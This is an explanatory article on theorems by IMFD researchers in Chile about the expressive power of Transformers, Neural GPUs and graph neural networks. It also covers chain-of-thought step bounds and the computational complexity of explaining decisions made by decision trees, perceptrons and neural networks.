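# What Researchers at Chile's IMFD Proved About the Power and Interpretability of Neural Models

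## Who are these researchers, and can a Transformer run any algorithm?

The Millennium Institute for Foundational Research on Data (IMFD, from its Spanish name) is a Chilean research centre that studies data, from its mathematical foundations to its uses in science and society. It opened in June 2018 with money from the state's Millennium Science Initiative. Universidad de Chile and Universidad Católica de Chile lead it, and five other Chilean universities take part, according to *Chile's New Interdisciplinary Institute for Foundational Research on Data*.

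Most of IMFD's theorems about machine learning come from four researchers. Pablo Barceló came to the subject from logic and database theory. In 2024 he directed the Institute for Mathematical and Computational Engineering at Universidad Católica (Inria Chile, 2024). Jorge Pérez worked at Universidad de Chile. Marcelo Arenas, a computer scientist at Universidad Católica, is IMFD's director, according to the university's *Millennium Institute for Foundational Research on Data*. Bernardo Subercaseaux co-authored the results on explanation.

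These researchers study what a given architecture can compute when its weights can be chosen freely, and how hard it is to explain why a trained model gave a particular answer. Both questions require a few ideas from theoretical computer science. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of an algorithm. It has finitely many states and a head that reads and writes symbols, one cell at a time, on an endless tape. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves such a problem. First-order logic is the logic of "for all" and "there exists" over the elements of a structure, such as the letters of a word or the nodes of a graph.

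The earliest result concerns the Transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. In *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) asked whether Transformers are Turing complete, meaning that they recognise exactly the sets of strings ("languages") that Turing machines recognise. This question concerns expressive power, or what a Transformer could compute with some choice of weights, whether or not training would find them.

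### A Transformer without positions

In their set-up, an encoder receives the string as a sequence of vectors. A decoder emits vectors one at a time, computing each from the encoder's output and everything it has emitted so far. The network accepts the string if the decoder ever emits a vector from a designated final set. Pérez and colleagues require that translating letters into vectors and testing for final vectors both be easy to compute, since otherwise either step could perform the whole algorithm.

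Vectors at different positions interact only through attention. Each position has a query, which the network scores against a key at every position. A normalising function turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the result is the weighted average of the values at those positions. Practical Transformers normalise with softmax, which gives every position some weight. The 2019 proof uses hard attention, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring position, or splits it equally among positions that tie for the highest score.

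Averaging discards the length of a string as well as the order of its letters. Half the letters are a's in both aabb and aaabbb, so every average comes out the same, and a Transformer without information about positions must treat the two strings alike. But aabb has two a's and aaabbb has three, so no such network can test whether the number of a's is even, a task that a machine with two states and no tape can do.

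The same network can tell whether a string has more a's than b's, which no finite-state machine can do. It represents each a as +1 and each b as −1, and its attention weighs all positions equally. The resulting average is the number of a's minus the number of b's, divided by the length, and it is positive exactly when the a's are in the majority. So the power of the bare architecture is low, but it doesn't fit into the usual hierarchy of machines.

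### Simulating a Turing machine

Practical Transformers add a positional encoding, a vector that depends only on position, to each input vector. Pérez and colleagues proved that the architecture is Turing complete with this addition. For each Turing machine, they constructed a Transformer that simulates it step by step.

The decoder outputs one vector per step of the machine. The vector for time i records the machine's state, the symbol under its head and the direction of its last move. Given the vectors up to time i, the decoder needs the state and the symbol at time i + 1 to produce the next vector.

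The state is easy to compute. A small feed-forward network in the first decoder layer is a lookup table for the machine's transition rule. Given a state and a symbol, it returns the next state, the symbol to write, and the direction of the move (+1 for right, −1 for left). It does this for all earlier times too, so the later layers can use the full history of writes and moves.

The symbol is harder to determine, because nothing in the network stores the tape, and the machine may have written the cell it is about to read thousands of steps ago. The second decoder layer therefore works out the head's position, which is the sum of all the moves so far. Attention cannot add the moves, but it can average them with equal weights, which gives the sum divided by the number of steps. The layer keeps this fraction, and the positional encoding, which contains i, 1/i and 1/i², allows the next layer to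 compare fractions with different denominators.

The third layer then finds the latest earlier time at which the head stood on the same cell, and copies the symbol that the machine wrote at that time. If there is no such time, the symbol is a blank. (While the machine is still reading its input, the decoder takes the symbols from the encoder instead.)

Suppose the head visits cells 1, 2, 3, 2 at times 0, 1, 2, 3. At time 3 it is back on cell 2, which it last visited at time 1, so the symbol needed is the one written at time 1. Attention has to pick out that time from the candidates 0, 1 and 2. Write c(j) for the cell at time j. It is enough to give each candidate j the quantity

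[c(3) − c(j) + 1/9] / [3(j + 1)]

and to attend to the candidate for which it lies closest to zero. For j = 0 it is about 0.37, for j = 1 about 0.02, and for j = 2 about −0.10. Time 1 wins. The small term 1/9 is there for cells that the head has visited several times: without it all those visits would score exactly zero and tie, and with it the division by j + 1 favours the latest.

The construction uses one encoder layer, three decoder layers and vectors of dimension 2|Q| + 4|Σ| + 11, where |Q| is the number of states and |Σ| is the number of symbols. A machine with five states and three symbols needs vectors of 33 numbers, no matter how long the input or the run is.

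The journal version, *Attention is Turing Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021), makes the theorem more informative by requiring every vector the decoder outputs to encode a letter of a finite alphabet. No single output can then carry an unbounded amount of information, so the machine's memory must be stored in the sequence of outputs, much as it is when a language model writes out its intermediate steps.

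### The Neural GPU

The 2019 paper has a second theorem, which the journal version leaves out. It concerns the Neural GPU, an architecture that Kaiser and Sutskever proposed in 2016 for learning algorithms from examples, and which others later trained to multiply decimal numbers. Its memory is a grid S of cells, each holding a vector, and it updates all of them at once:

Sᵗ = U ⊙ Sᵗ⁻¹ + (1 − U) ⊙ F(R ⊙ Sᵗ⁻¹)

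Here ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. U and R are gates with values between 0 and 1. A cell keeps its old content where U is 1 and takes the new content F where U is 0, while R controls how much of the old content goes into F. The network computes U, R and F by convolution, so each cell's next value depends on the cell and its neighbours.

This resembles a cellular automaton, so people had argued that Neural GPUs must be Turing complete. But cellular automata are Turing complete because they have an unlimited supply of cells, and a Neural GPU has only as many as its input requires. Pérez and colleagues instead simulated a recurrent network, which reads its input letter by letter and updates a single state vector. Siegelmann and Sontag had shown in the 1990s that recurrent networks of fixed size are Turing complete, because one number with enough digits can hold an entire stack. They write a stack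 of bits as a fraction in base 4, with the digit 3 for a one and the digit 1 for a zero, so the stack 10 becomes 3/4 + 1/16. The top bit of a stack x is 4x − 2, clipped to the range from 0 to 1.

The simulation stores the input's letters in a column of cells. At step t, the gates let cell t combine its letter with the state in the previous cell, which gives the recurrent network's state after t letters. The gates then clear the previous cell. A second set of entries follows one step behind and carries the decoding phase. When it reaches the last cell, it keeps updating there for as long as the recurrent network would run.

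All this requires the network to detect where the column ends. Zero padding makes that possible because a convolution that extends past the edge reads zeros there. The theorem fails with circular convolution, where the first and last cells are neighbours. On the inputs aaa and aaaa, every cell then starts with the same content as its neighbours, so all cells stay equal and evolve identically on both inputs. The network therefore cannot distinguish odd lengths from even ones, which a Turing machine can do.

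### What the proof assumes

The Transformer theorem assumes hard attention, numbers with as many digits as the computation needs, and an unlimited number of output steps.

The assumption of arbitrary precision matters most, as the authors themselves show. If numbers have a fixed number of digits, a positional encoding can take only finitely many values. Adding it to the input then only enlarges the alphabet, and the argument about proportions applies again. *Big Bird* (2020), which extends the theorem to sparse attention, where each position attends to only some of the others, calls the assumption unrealistic but unavoidable, because a Transformer without it is a finite-state machine. The assumption is still milder here than for recurrent networks. A recurrent network stores the tape in its state, so it needs digits in proportion to the tape's length, as *The Expressive Power of Low Precision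 Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out. The Transformer's numbers are positions and ratios of positions, and writing down a position takes only about as many digits as its logarithm.

In *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026) showed that transformers with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, softmax and no positional encodings can count each letter up to some fixed cap and do nothing else. They can check whether a text has exactly five a's, but not whether it has more a's than b's. Transformers with arbitrary precision and no positional encodings can do the second but not the first, so neither model can do everything the other can. The researchers also found that the output, if it doesn't stop, ends in a loop.

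Hard attention turned out to be unnecessary. Pérez and colleagues needed it to fetch the content of one position, because softmax returns a blend of positions. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025), Jiang, Hahn and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating a counter machine instead of a Turing machine. A counter machine's memory is a few whole numbers that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. This suits softmax attention, which is good at counting but bad at locating a Turing machine's head. Their networks scale the attention scores with the logarithm of the input's length, and for arbitrary languages they also need relative positional encodings, which depend on one token's position relative to another. Without these encodings, the construction covers every recognisable language over a one-letter alphabet but cannot handle palindromes. *On the Turing Completeness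 of Transformers and Agents* (2026) uses rounding to turn softmax into hard attention. If the best score leads by a wide enough margin, the other weights round to zero and the position with the best score gets a weight of exactly one.

A network that can express an algorithm may not be able to learn it, as the 2021 paper acknowledges. Lin and Barceló (2025) give parity as the standard example in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*. Some softmax Transformer computes whether the number of a's is even, yet training hardly ever finds it, probably because changing any one letter changes the answer. Transformers easily learn majority, where most single changes make no difference. Alongside their theorem, Jiang and colleagues guarantee that an idealised training procedure, given all inputs up to some sufficient length, will arrive at a network that is correct at every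 length. This goes further than the 2019 proof, but the procedure is not the gradient descent that engineers use.

### How much depends on the intermediate steps

Without the output steps, what a Transformer can compute is completely different. Researchers measure this by comparison with Boolean circuits, which are networks of logical gates. The class AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using "and", "or" and "not" gates, where "and" and "or" gates can take any number of inputs. TC⁰ also allows gates that output true when most of their inputs are true. Parity and majority are in TC⁰ but not in AC⁰.

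*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what researchers have proved about what Transformers can compute. A Transformer that has a constant number of layers and must answer immediately stays within the circuit classes AC⁰ or TC⁰, depending on how its attention works. Each layer can be replaced with a constant-depth circuit, and stacking a constant number of these circuits still gives constant depth. If each attention head selects a single position, "and", "or" and "not" gates suffice, and the result is in AC⁰. If heads average over positions, using numbers whose digit count grows as the logarithm of the input length, the circuit needs majority gates, and the result is in TC⁰. Most theorists think TC⁰ is much smaller than polynomial time, but nobody has proved that the two even differ.

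Chain of thought, the intermediate text that a language model writes and rereads before it answers, gradually lifts the limit. Kolaitis and Sengupta give the following bounds for an input of length n. The bounds hold under slightly different assumptions about attention and, in the last row, precision.

| Intermediate tokens | What the Transformer can recognise |
|---|---|
| None | Only languages in TC⁰ |
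| About log n | Still only languages in TC⁰ |
| About n | Everything decidable in linear time, nothing beyond quadratic time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the languages decidable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine recognises |

The 2019 theorem belongs in the last row, although nobody spoke of chain of thought at the time. Its method is still used. In the usual proof, as the survey describes it, the Transformer sums the head's moves to recover its position, finds the last visit to that cell, and reads what the machine wrote there. In 2024, Merrill and Sabharwal adapted these techniques to decoder-only Transformers, the type used in most current language models.

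### Hard attention, logic and rank

Barceló has since worked on more detailed results for both ends of the table. In *Logical Languages Accepted by Transformer Encoders with Hard Attention* (2023), Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues used logic to describe the case with no intermediate steps. A first-order sentence can express that a word begins with a, ends with b, and alternates between the two. If the logic can also use any property that depends only on a position and the word's length, such as "is even" or "is the midpoint", it can define the words that consist of some number of a's followed by equally many b's, by requiring an a at every position up to and including the midpoint and a b at every position after it.

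They proved that encoders whose heads each select a single position recognise every language definable in this way. First-order formulas can refer to several positions at once, while an encoder keeps one vector per position, so the proof uses linear temporal logic, whose formulas ("from here on, a until b") are true or false at one position at a time. By a classical theorem of Kamp's, the two logics define the same languages over words. The encoder can then evaluate a formula starting from its innermost parts, storing the truth value of each part at each position.

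These encoders still cannot recognise every language in AC⁰. Some circuit families in that class accept every string with at least two thirds ones and reject every string with at most one third, and no encoder of this type recognises the language of such a family. Encoders whose heads average over tied positions can do more, since they can recognise languages defined in a richer logic that counts how often a property holds before or after a position. This logic can define majority, and also parity, because the number of a's is even exactly when the word can be cut so that both sides contain equally many a's.

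Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought*, found the exact minimum number of intermediate steps that a decoder with one layer and one hard-attention head needs to compute a given function. This minimum equals the function's rank, a quantity that Ehrenfeucht and Haussler introduced in learning theory to measure decision trees. In a tree of yes/no questions, a leaf has rank 0. A branching point has the larger of its two children's ranks or, if they are equal, that rank plus one. A function's rank is the lowest root rank among the trees that compute it.

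An equivalent definition of rank makes the connection easier to see. Suppose you can ask questions of the form "is the letter at position i equal to x?" and you count only the yes answers. The rank is the number of yes answers you need in the worst case. A hard-attention head finds one yes answer in a single step. Its scores order all possible pairs of position and letter, and it returns the first pair that is true of the input.

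The list 3, 1, 5, 2, 6, 7, 4 can be read as a function that sends 1 to 3, 2 to 1, 3 to 5, and so on. Applying it three times, starting at 1, gives 3, then 5, then 6. A decoder can do this in three steps, one for each application. Barceló and colleagues proved that it cannot use fewer, because t applications require t steps whenever the list has more than 2t entries. Finding the k-th 1 in a string of 0s and 1s likewise requires k steps if the string is long enough. Extra heads can reduce the number of steps for some functions, by at most a factor equal to the number of heads, but they do not reduce it for either of these tasks when the input is long enough. The lower bounds hold for vectors of any dimension and numbers of any precision.

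The exact match with rank covers only a single layer. For hard-attention Transformers with several layers, *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) gives lower bounds on the number of steps for a range of algorithmic problems.

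## Which properties of a graph can a graph neural network recognise?

A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as input, for example a molecule, whose nodes are atoms and whose edges are bonds. In the simplest case it answers a yes/no question about each node. Every node starts with a vector that records its colour, which is one of finitely many labels. In each layer, every node aggregates its neighbours' vectors into one, usually by adding them up, and combines the result with its own vector:

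new vector of v = COM(old vector of v, AGG(old vectors of v's neighbours))

After a fixed number of layers, a final function turns each node's vector into a yes-or-no answer. In *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues (2020) call this design an aggregate-combine network, or AC-GNN. All nodes use the same functions, so one network can run on graphs of any size.

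### What the colouring test leaves open

The Weisfeiler-Leman test, from 1968, is a fast but imperfect way to check whether two graphs have the same structure. It recolours the nodes in rounds, giving two nodes the same new colour only if they had the same old colour and the same number of neighbours of each colour. In 2019, Morris and colleagues and Xu and colleagues independently proved that some GNN can separate two nodes exactly when this procedure gives them different colours, as Grohe (2021) explains in *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks*. Neither the test nor any AC-GNN can distinguish a cycle of six nodes from a pair of triangles, because in both graphs every node has two neighbours that look just like itself.

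That result establishes which pairs of nodes some network can separate, and the network may change from pair to pair. It doesn't establish which properties one fixed network can compute on every graph.

Cai, Fürer and Immerman proved in 1992 that two nodes of a graph get the same colours exactly when they satisfy the same formulas of FOC2, which is first-order logic with two variables and counting. Even so, the properties that AC-GNNs can compute are not exactly the FOC2 properties. The theorem compares nodes within one graph, where a fact about the whole graph, such as "there is a blue node", is true for both nodes or for neither. Such a fact never distinguishes the two nodes, but a network whose output depends on it must still compute whether it is true.

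### Two logics for describing nodes

Barceló and colleagues considered the node properties that a first-order formula can define. FOC2 allows only the variables x and y, but it adds quantifiers of the form ∃≥N, "there are at least N nodes such that". Writing E(x, y) for "x and y are neighbours", an example is

Red(x) ∧ ∃y (¬E(x, y) ∧ ∃≥2 x (E(y, x) ∧ Blue(x)))

The formula is true of x if x is red and some node that is not a neighbour of x has at least two blue neighbours. It reuses the variable x for the blue nodes. Without the counting quantifier, it would need a third variable.

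Graded modal logic is the part of FOC2 whose quantifiers range only over neighbours. Its formulas are the colours and anything built from them with "not", "and" and "at least N neighbours of x satisfy φ". It can express "x is red and has at least two blue neighbours", but not the formula above, which refers to a node that x has no edge to. The same logic, under the name ALCQ, underlies the web ontology language OWL 2.

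The main theorem of Barceló and colleagues is that an AC-GNN can compute a first-order property if and only if graded modal logic can express it.

### Turning a formula into layers

One half of the proof builds a network from a formula. The network aggregates by summing and uses the truncated ReLU as its activation function σ(z), which is 0 when z is negative, 1 when z is above 1, and z in between.

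Two layers can check whether "x is red and has at least two blue neighbours". The first layer computes c = σ(number of blue neighbours − 1) and keeps a copy of the node's colour. The second layer computes σ(red + c − 1), where "red" is 1 for red nodes and 0 for others.

| Node | Blue neighbours | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | σ(0) = 0 | σ(1 + 0 − 1) = 0 |
| Red | 3 | σ(2) = 1 | σ(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 |
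| Green | 3 | σ(2) = 1 | σ(0 + 1 − 1) = 0 |

The last row shows why the truncation is needed. Without it, the green node would enter the second layer with a 2, end up with 0 + 2 − 1 = 1, and get a yes.

The general construction gives every subformula its own entry in the vector. "At least N neighbours satisfy φ" becomes σ(count − N + 1), "and" becomes σ(a + b − 1), and "not" becomes σ(1 − a). All layers can share the same weights. The entries for the simplest subformulas become correct first and stay correct, so a network with as many layers as subformulas evaluates the whole formula correctly.

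The other half of the proof shows that AC-GNNs can compute no other first-order property. All the walks from a node, including those that turn back, form a tree, which is all that an AC-GNN can take into account. Otto proved in 2019 that if graded modal logic cannot express a first-order property, then there are two nodes with identical trees, only one of which has the property. An AC-GNN must give both nodes the same answer, so it is wrong about one of them. "x lies on a triangle" is such a property, since a node on a triangle and a node on a six-cycle have the same tree. The argument works for any aggregation and combination functions.

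### Why a distant blue node defeats the network

No AC-GNN can compute the property "x is red and some blue node exists anywhere in the graph". In a chain of L + 2 red nodes, the property is false at the first node, and recolouring the last node blue makes it true. But information moves only one edge per layer and the last node is L + 1 edges away, so an AC-GNN with L layers gives the same output at the first node in both cases. Adding layers only makes the required chain longer, and if the blue node is in a separate component, no number of layers is enough.

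A readout solves this by giving each layer an extra input that aggregates the vectors of all nodes in the graph. Barceló and colleagues call a network with readouts an aggregate-combine-readout network, or ACR-GNN. One layer computes σ(number of blue nodes in the graph), which is 1 if there are any, and the next combines this with red using "and", as before.

Readouts also let the network check statements about non-neighbours, by subtraction. In the FOC2 example, the network marks every node that has at least two blue neighbours, then subtracts the number of marked nodes among x's neighbours from the number in the whole graph. If the result is greater than zero, some non-neighbour of x has at least two blue neighbours. In this way, ACR-GNNs can compute every FOC2 property.

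In principle, a single readout at the end is enough. The proof uses prime numbers to encode a node's whole surroundings as one integer. For example, a node numbered 1 with neighbours numbered 0, 0 and 1 gets 2 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 90, and factorising 90 recovers all four numbers. The integers become enormous after a few layers, and the researchers present this network only as a theoretical device.

### Do trained networks behave this way?

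The theorems concern what a network can compute with some choice of weights. To test what networks learn in training, the researchers generated graphs with five colours and labelled each node by whether it was red and the graph contained a blue node. They trained on 5,000 graphs of 50 to 100 nodes and tested on 500 graphs of similar size and 500 of 100 to 200 nodes. Half the graphs had no blue node. Some datasets consisted of lines, with the red nodes in one half and any blue nodes in the other, and others of random graphs. GIN, which Xu and colleagues designed to match the separating power of the Weisfeiler-Leman test, is also an aggregate-combine network.

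| Network | Lines, similar size | Lines, larger | Random, similar size | Random, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-GNN, 5 layers | 88.6% | 89.2% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| AC-GNN, 7 layers | 89.2% | 89.7% | 96.5% | 95.8% |
| GIN, 7 layers | 86.4% | 87.0% | 81.9% | 81.3% |
| ACR-GNN, 1 layer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only about a quarter of the nodes had the property, so labelling every node negative would have scored about 76%. Compared with that baseline, the AC-GNNs learned rather little on lines, and they could not fit even the training graphs. They did better on random graphs because distances there are short. The seven-layer AC-GNN reached 99.5% on random graphs with twice as many edges as nodes. A network can therefore score well on a test without being able to compute the property in general.

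The researchers also tested harder formulas, starting with "between 8 and 10 nodes that are not neighbours of x are blue" and nesting further conditions of the same kind around it. ACR-GNNs scored 100% on the first formula, even on larger graphs, where AC-GNNs fell to 67.1%. With one more level of nesting, a three-layer ACR-GNN scored 90.2% on graphs of similar size and 83.6% on larger ones. With two more levels, it reached only 81.7% on its training data, although the theorem guarantees that some ACR-GNN computes the formula perfectly. On the larger graphs, ACR-GNNs scored between 74.8% and 77.3% on this last formula. Only 23% of the nodes in those graphs satisfied it, so answering no for every node would have scored about 77%.

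The readout also did not help on the one real dataset, a benchmark of protein interactions. The best AC-GNN had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 97.5, and the best ACR-GNN had 95.4. This may be because the labels in that benchmark do not depend on distant nodes.

### Readout networks go beyond FOC2

ACR-GNNs compute every FOC2 property, but Barceló and colleagues left open whether they also compute first-order properties that FOC2 cannot express. Five years later, in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2* (C2 is another name for FOC2), Hauke and Wałęga (2025) showed that they do. Their example is the property that a graph's directed edges form a strict linear order, which means the nodes can be arranged in a row with an edge from each node to every later one.

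The usual definition of an order requires transitivity (if x points to y and y points to z, then x points to z), which takes three variables to state. Hauke and Wałęga replaced transitivity with a condition on edge counts. When every pair of nodes has an edge in exactly one direction, the graph is a linear order if and only if no two nodes have the same number of incoming edges.

Their network checks this with powers of ten. In an order of four nodes, the nodes have 0, 1, 2 and 3 incoming edges, so the first layer gives them the values 1, 10, 100 and 1000. In the second layer, each node adds up the values of the nodes that point to it, which gives 0, 1, 11 and 111. A readout then checks that the powers of ten are all different and that a node with n incoming edges has a sum consisting of n ones.

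FOC2 fails because no single formula can detect certain edge reversals in very long orders. If a, b and c are three consecutive nodes in the middle of such an order, reversing the edge from a to c creates a cycle, so the graph is no longer an order. A fixed FOC2 formula can count only up to some fixed number, and in the middle of a long enough order every node has more incoming and outgoing edges than that, so the formula gives the same answer on both graphs. The network can distinguish them because a, b and c have equally many incoming edges after the reversal. Hauke and Wałęga extended the result to undirected graphs, the setting of the original question, by replacing each directed edge with a short path whose colours show the direction.

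Funk and Kojelis (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout*, showed that ordinary sums and ReLU, which is max(0, z), are enough to give GNNs this extra power. It doesn't depend on functions such as powers of ten, which engineers don't build into GNNs. Their network tests whether a graph with n nodes has exactly n(n − 1)/2 edges and exactly n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 walks of two steps, which is true only of linear orders. With three nodes, a linear order has three edges and one such walk, while a directed cycle fails the test because it has three edges but three such walks.

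They also traced the power to aggregation that counts neighbours without a cap. If aggregation ignores counts above some cap, ACR-GNNs compute exactly the first-order properties expressible in graded modal logic with added quantifiers of the form "at least N nodes in the graph", even if the readout has no cap. This logic is weaker than FOC2. It also captures exactly the first-order properties that ACR-GNNs compute on graphs where no node has more than a fixed number of neighbours, as in molecules. Cuenca Grau, Feng and Wałęga (2025), in *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic*, had already found an exact match for networks that cap counts in both aggregation and readout. Nobody has yet found a logic that describes the first-order power of unrestricted ACR-GNNs.

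### Beyond first-order properties

AC-GNNs also compute properties that no first-order formula defines, such as "x has more red neighbours than blue ones". *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations* (Benedikt, Lu and Tan, 2024) describes everything that certain GNNs compute, using a logic whose quantifiers are linear inequalities between counts. The result covers networks with rational weights and activation functions that, like the truncated ReLU, are constant below one threshold and above another. The values in such a network are fractions with a common denominator, and only finitely many of these lie between the thresholds. Each layer can therefore output only finitely many vectors, and one formula per vector describes the network completely.

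They used this to study verification, starting with the most basic question, which is whether any graph has a node that the network accepts. For AC-GNNs with truncated ReLU, an algorithm can always answer this, although the problem is PSPACE-complete and so at least as hard as any NP problem. On undirected graphs, adding a readout makes the question undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every network. Replacing truncated ReLU with ordinary ReLU has the same effect, even without a readout. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) shows that the question becomes decidable again, though still extremely hard, for networks that store numbers with limited precision, as real ones do. *Degree-bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard* (2026) rules out any polynomial-time algorithm even when the search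 is limited to graphs whose nodes have few neighbours.

The choice of activation function also affects what a network can compute. In *A Logical View of GNN-Style Computation and the Role of Activation Functions*, Barceló, Geerts and colleagues (2025) studied AC-GNNs that output a number for each node. Without an activation function, these networks can compute only weighted sums of walk counts, such as the number of three-step walks from the node that end at a blue node. Under mild conditions, all activation functions that are eventually constant give networks the same expressive power. ReLU networks are strictly more expressive, even if the others can also include layers without an activation function.

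None of this helps an AC-GNN recognise a triangle. But many real datasets give each node a unique identifier, such as its coordinates in space. Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues (2026) asked in *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* what GNNs can compute with identifiers if the answer must not depend on which node has which identifier. With sums and arbitrary combination functions, they can compute every property that depends only on the graph within a fixed distance of the node, including whether it lies on a triangle. With continuous combination functions, identifiers add nothing if the network must output a positive number for yes and a negative one for no. It is still unknown whether identifiers help networks that use sums and ReLU and may output zero for no.

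## Are some models provably harder to explain than others?

Researchers often say that decision trees and linear models are easier to interpret than deep neural networks. Without a definition of "interpret", nobody can prove or refute this. In a Spanish essay, *Interpretabilidad de modelos de inteligencia artificial con garantías formales*, Subercaseaux, whose master's thesis dealt with the problem, explains why a definition is worth having. Some existing methods produce uninformative explanations. In an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, the map of the pixels that count as evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". The results of experiments with human readers depend on the participants and the particular models. Such experiments don't settle which kind of model is easier to interpret, just as timing two programs on one machine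 doesn't settle which algorithm is faster.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposes defining interpretability by how hard it is for a computer to answer a given question about a model's decision. If the question belongs to a lower complexity class for one type of model than for another, the first type is more interpretable with respect to that question.

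This definition does not consider whether people can understand an explanation, so a computer might quickly find one that nobody can follow. The researchers accept this, and claim only to have found a formal notion of interpretability to compare with common beliefs, not the right one. In a second essay, *Complicaciones y complejidades de convivir con decisiones tomadas por modelos de IA*, Subercaseaux explains the underlying premise that if a model is interpretable, we should be able to find formal explanations of its decisions in reasonable time. On this premise, a hardness result counts against a model's interpretability, but an easy query does not prove that people will understand the model.

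### Four queries

The definition covers Boolean models, which take n features, each 1 (yes) or 0 (no), and return yes or no. A partial instance is an input in which some features are undefined, written ⊥. Its completions are all the ways of filling them in, so (1, ⊥, 0) has the completions (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0).

An explainability query is a precisely stated question about why a model classifies an input as it does. Barceló and colleagues studied the four below, and Subercaseaux illustrates three of them with a bank that turns down a loan:

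- Minimum change required: can flipping at most k features change the answer? ("With a home of your own, you would have got the loan.")
- Minimum sufficient reason: do k or fewer of the input's features fix the answer, whatever the other features are? ("The bank rejects everyone with a criminal record.")
- Check sufficient reason: does this particular set of features fix the answer?
- Count completions: how many completions of a partial instance get a yes? ("The bank rejects most married applicants without a steady job.")

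A perceptron, the simplest linear model, adds up the weights of the features that are 1 and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose the weights are (3, 2, 1), the threshold is 3 and the input is (1, 1, 1). The total is 6, so the output is yes. The first feature alone is a sufficient reason, because its weight is 3. The second and third features together are another, because their weights add up to 3. This second reason is minimal, because neither feature can be dropped, but it is not minimum, because the first feature alone is a smaller reason.

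Changing the answer requires flipping at least two features. Any single flip leaves a total of at least 3, while flipping the first two features leaves 1. The perceptron accepts five of the eight possible inputs: the four that start with 1, and (0, 1, 1).

### The comparison

A decision tree tests one feature at a time and branches on the result until it reaches a leaf marked yes or no. Free binary decision diagrams generalise decision trees by allowing branches to merge again, but no path tests the same feature twice. Barceló and colleagues compared these diagrams with perceptrons and with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), feed-forward neural networks that here use ReLU activations.

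| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. For problems in coNP, a computer can quickly check a "no" answer, in this case by looking at one completion that changes the model's answer. Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works in every case?", such as whether some small set of features fixes the answer for all values of the rest. #P contains counting problems, such as how many assignments make a logical formula true. Most theorists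 believe that Σ₂ᵖ contains harder problems than NP does, and that #P is harder still.

On these assumptions, MLPs are harder to explain than decision diagrams on every query, and harder than perceptrons on every query except counting. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for plain decision trees and easier for perceptrons, but counting is easier for trees.

So the ranking depends on the query, as the researchers concede. They say a more robust definition would have to avoid relying on particular queries, and they leave finding one as an open challenge. Even a small change to a query can affect the ranking. If some features are harder to change than others (getting a home is harder than getting a car), finding the easiest change becomes NP-complete for linear models but remains tractable for trees, Subercaseaux reports.

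### Where the differences come from

The example perceptron outputs yes when the first feature is 1 or when the second and third are both 1. A decision tree for the same function tests the first feature and outputs yes if it is 1. Otherwise, it tests the second feature and outputs no if that is 0. If the second feature is 1, the tree tests the third and outputs yes if it is 1 and no if it is 0.

To find the minimum change for (1, 1, 1), an algorithm works up from the leaves and gives each node the fewest flips needed to reach a "no" from there. A "no" leaf gets 0 and a "yes" leaf gets infinity. At every other node, the algorithm adds 1 to the value of the child that the input would not go to, then takes the smaller of the two children's values. The node for the third feature gets 1, the node for the second gets 1, and the root gets 2. Counting the accepted inputs also works from the leaves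 up. The node for the third feature accepts one of two possibilities, the node for the second one of four, and the root 4 + 1 = 5 of eight.

A smallest sufficient reason is harder to find because one set of features has to work on all branches. The proof converts a directed graph without cycles into a decision tree with one feature per node of the graph. The sufficient reasons for the all-ones input then correspond to the graph's dominating sets, which are sets of nodes such that every node outside the set has an edge from a node in it. Finding a smallest dominating set is NP-hard even in directed graphs without cycles.

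For a perceptron, the algorithm only needs to sort the features by importance. If the answer is yes, a feature's importance is its weight if the feature is 1, and minus its weight if it is 0. Fixing the k most important features is the best way to guarantee the answer with k features, and flipping them is the best way to change it, so the algorithm has to test only one set of features of each size.

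Counting is hard for perceptrons because it amounts to counting the ways to fill a knapsack without exceeding its capacity. In the example, the three rejected inputs are the selections from the weights 3, 2 and 1 that total at most 2. This difficulty depends on large weights. If the weights are small whole numbers, a standard algorithm counts quickly, and for any weights an efficient algorithm can approximate the count to any desired accuracy. Neither is possible for MLPs under the usual assumptions, so perceptrons and MLPs differ more on this query than the table shows.

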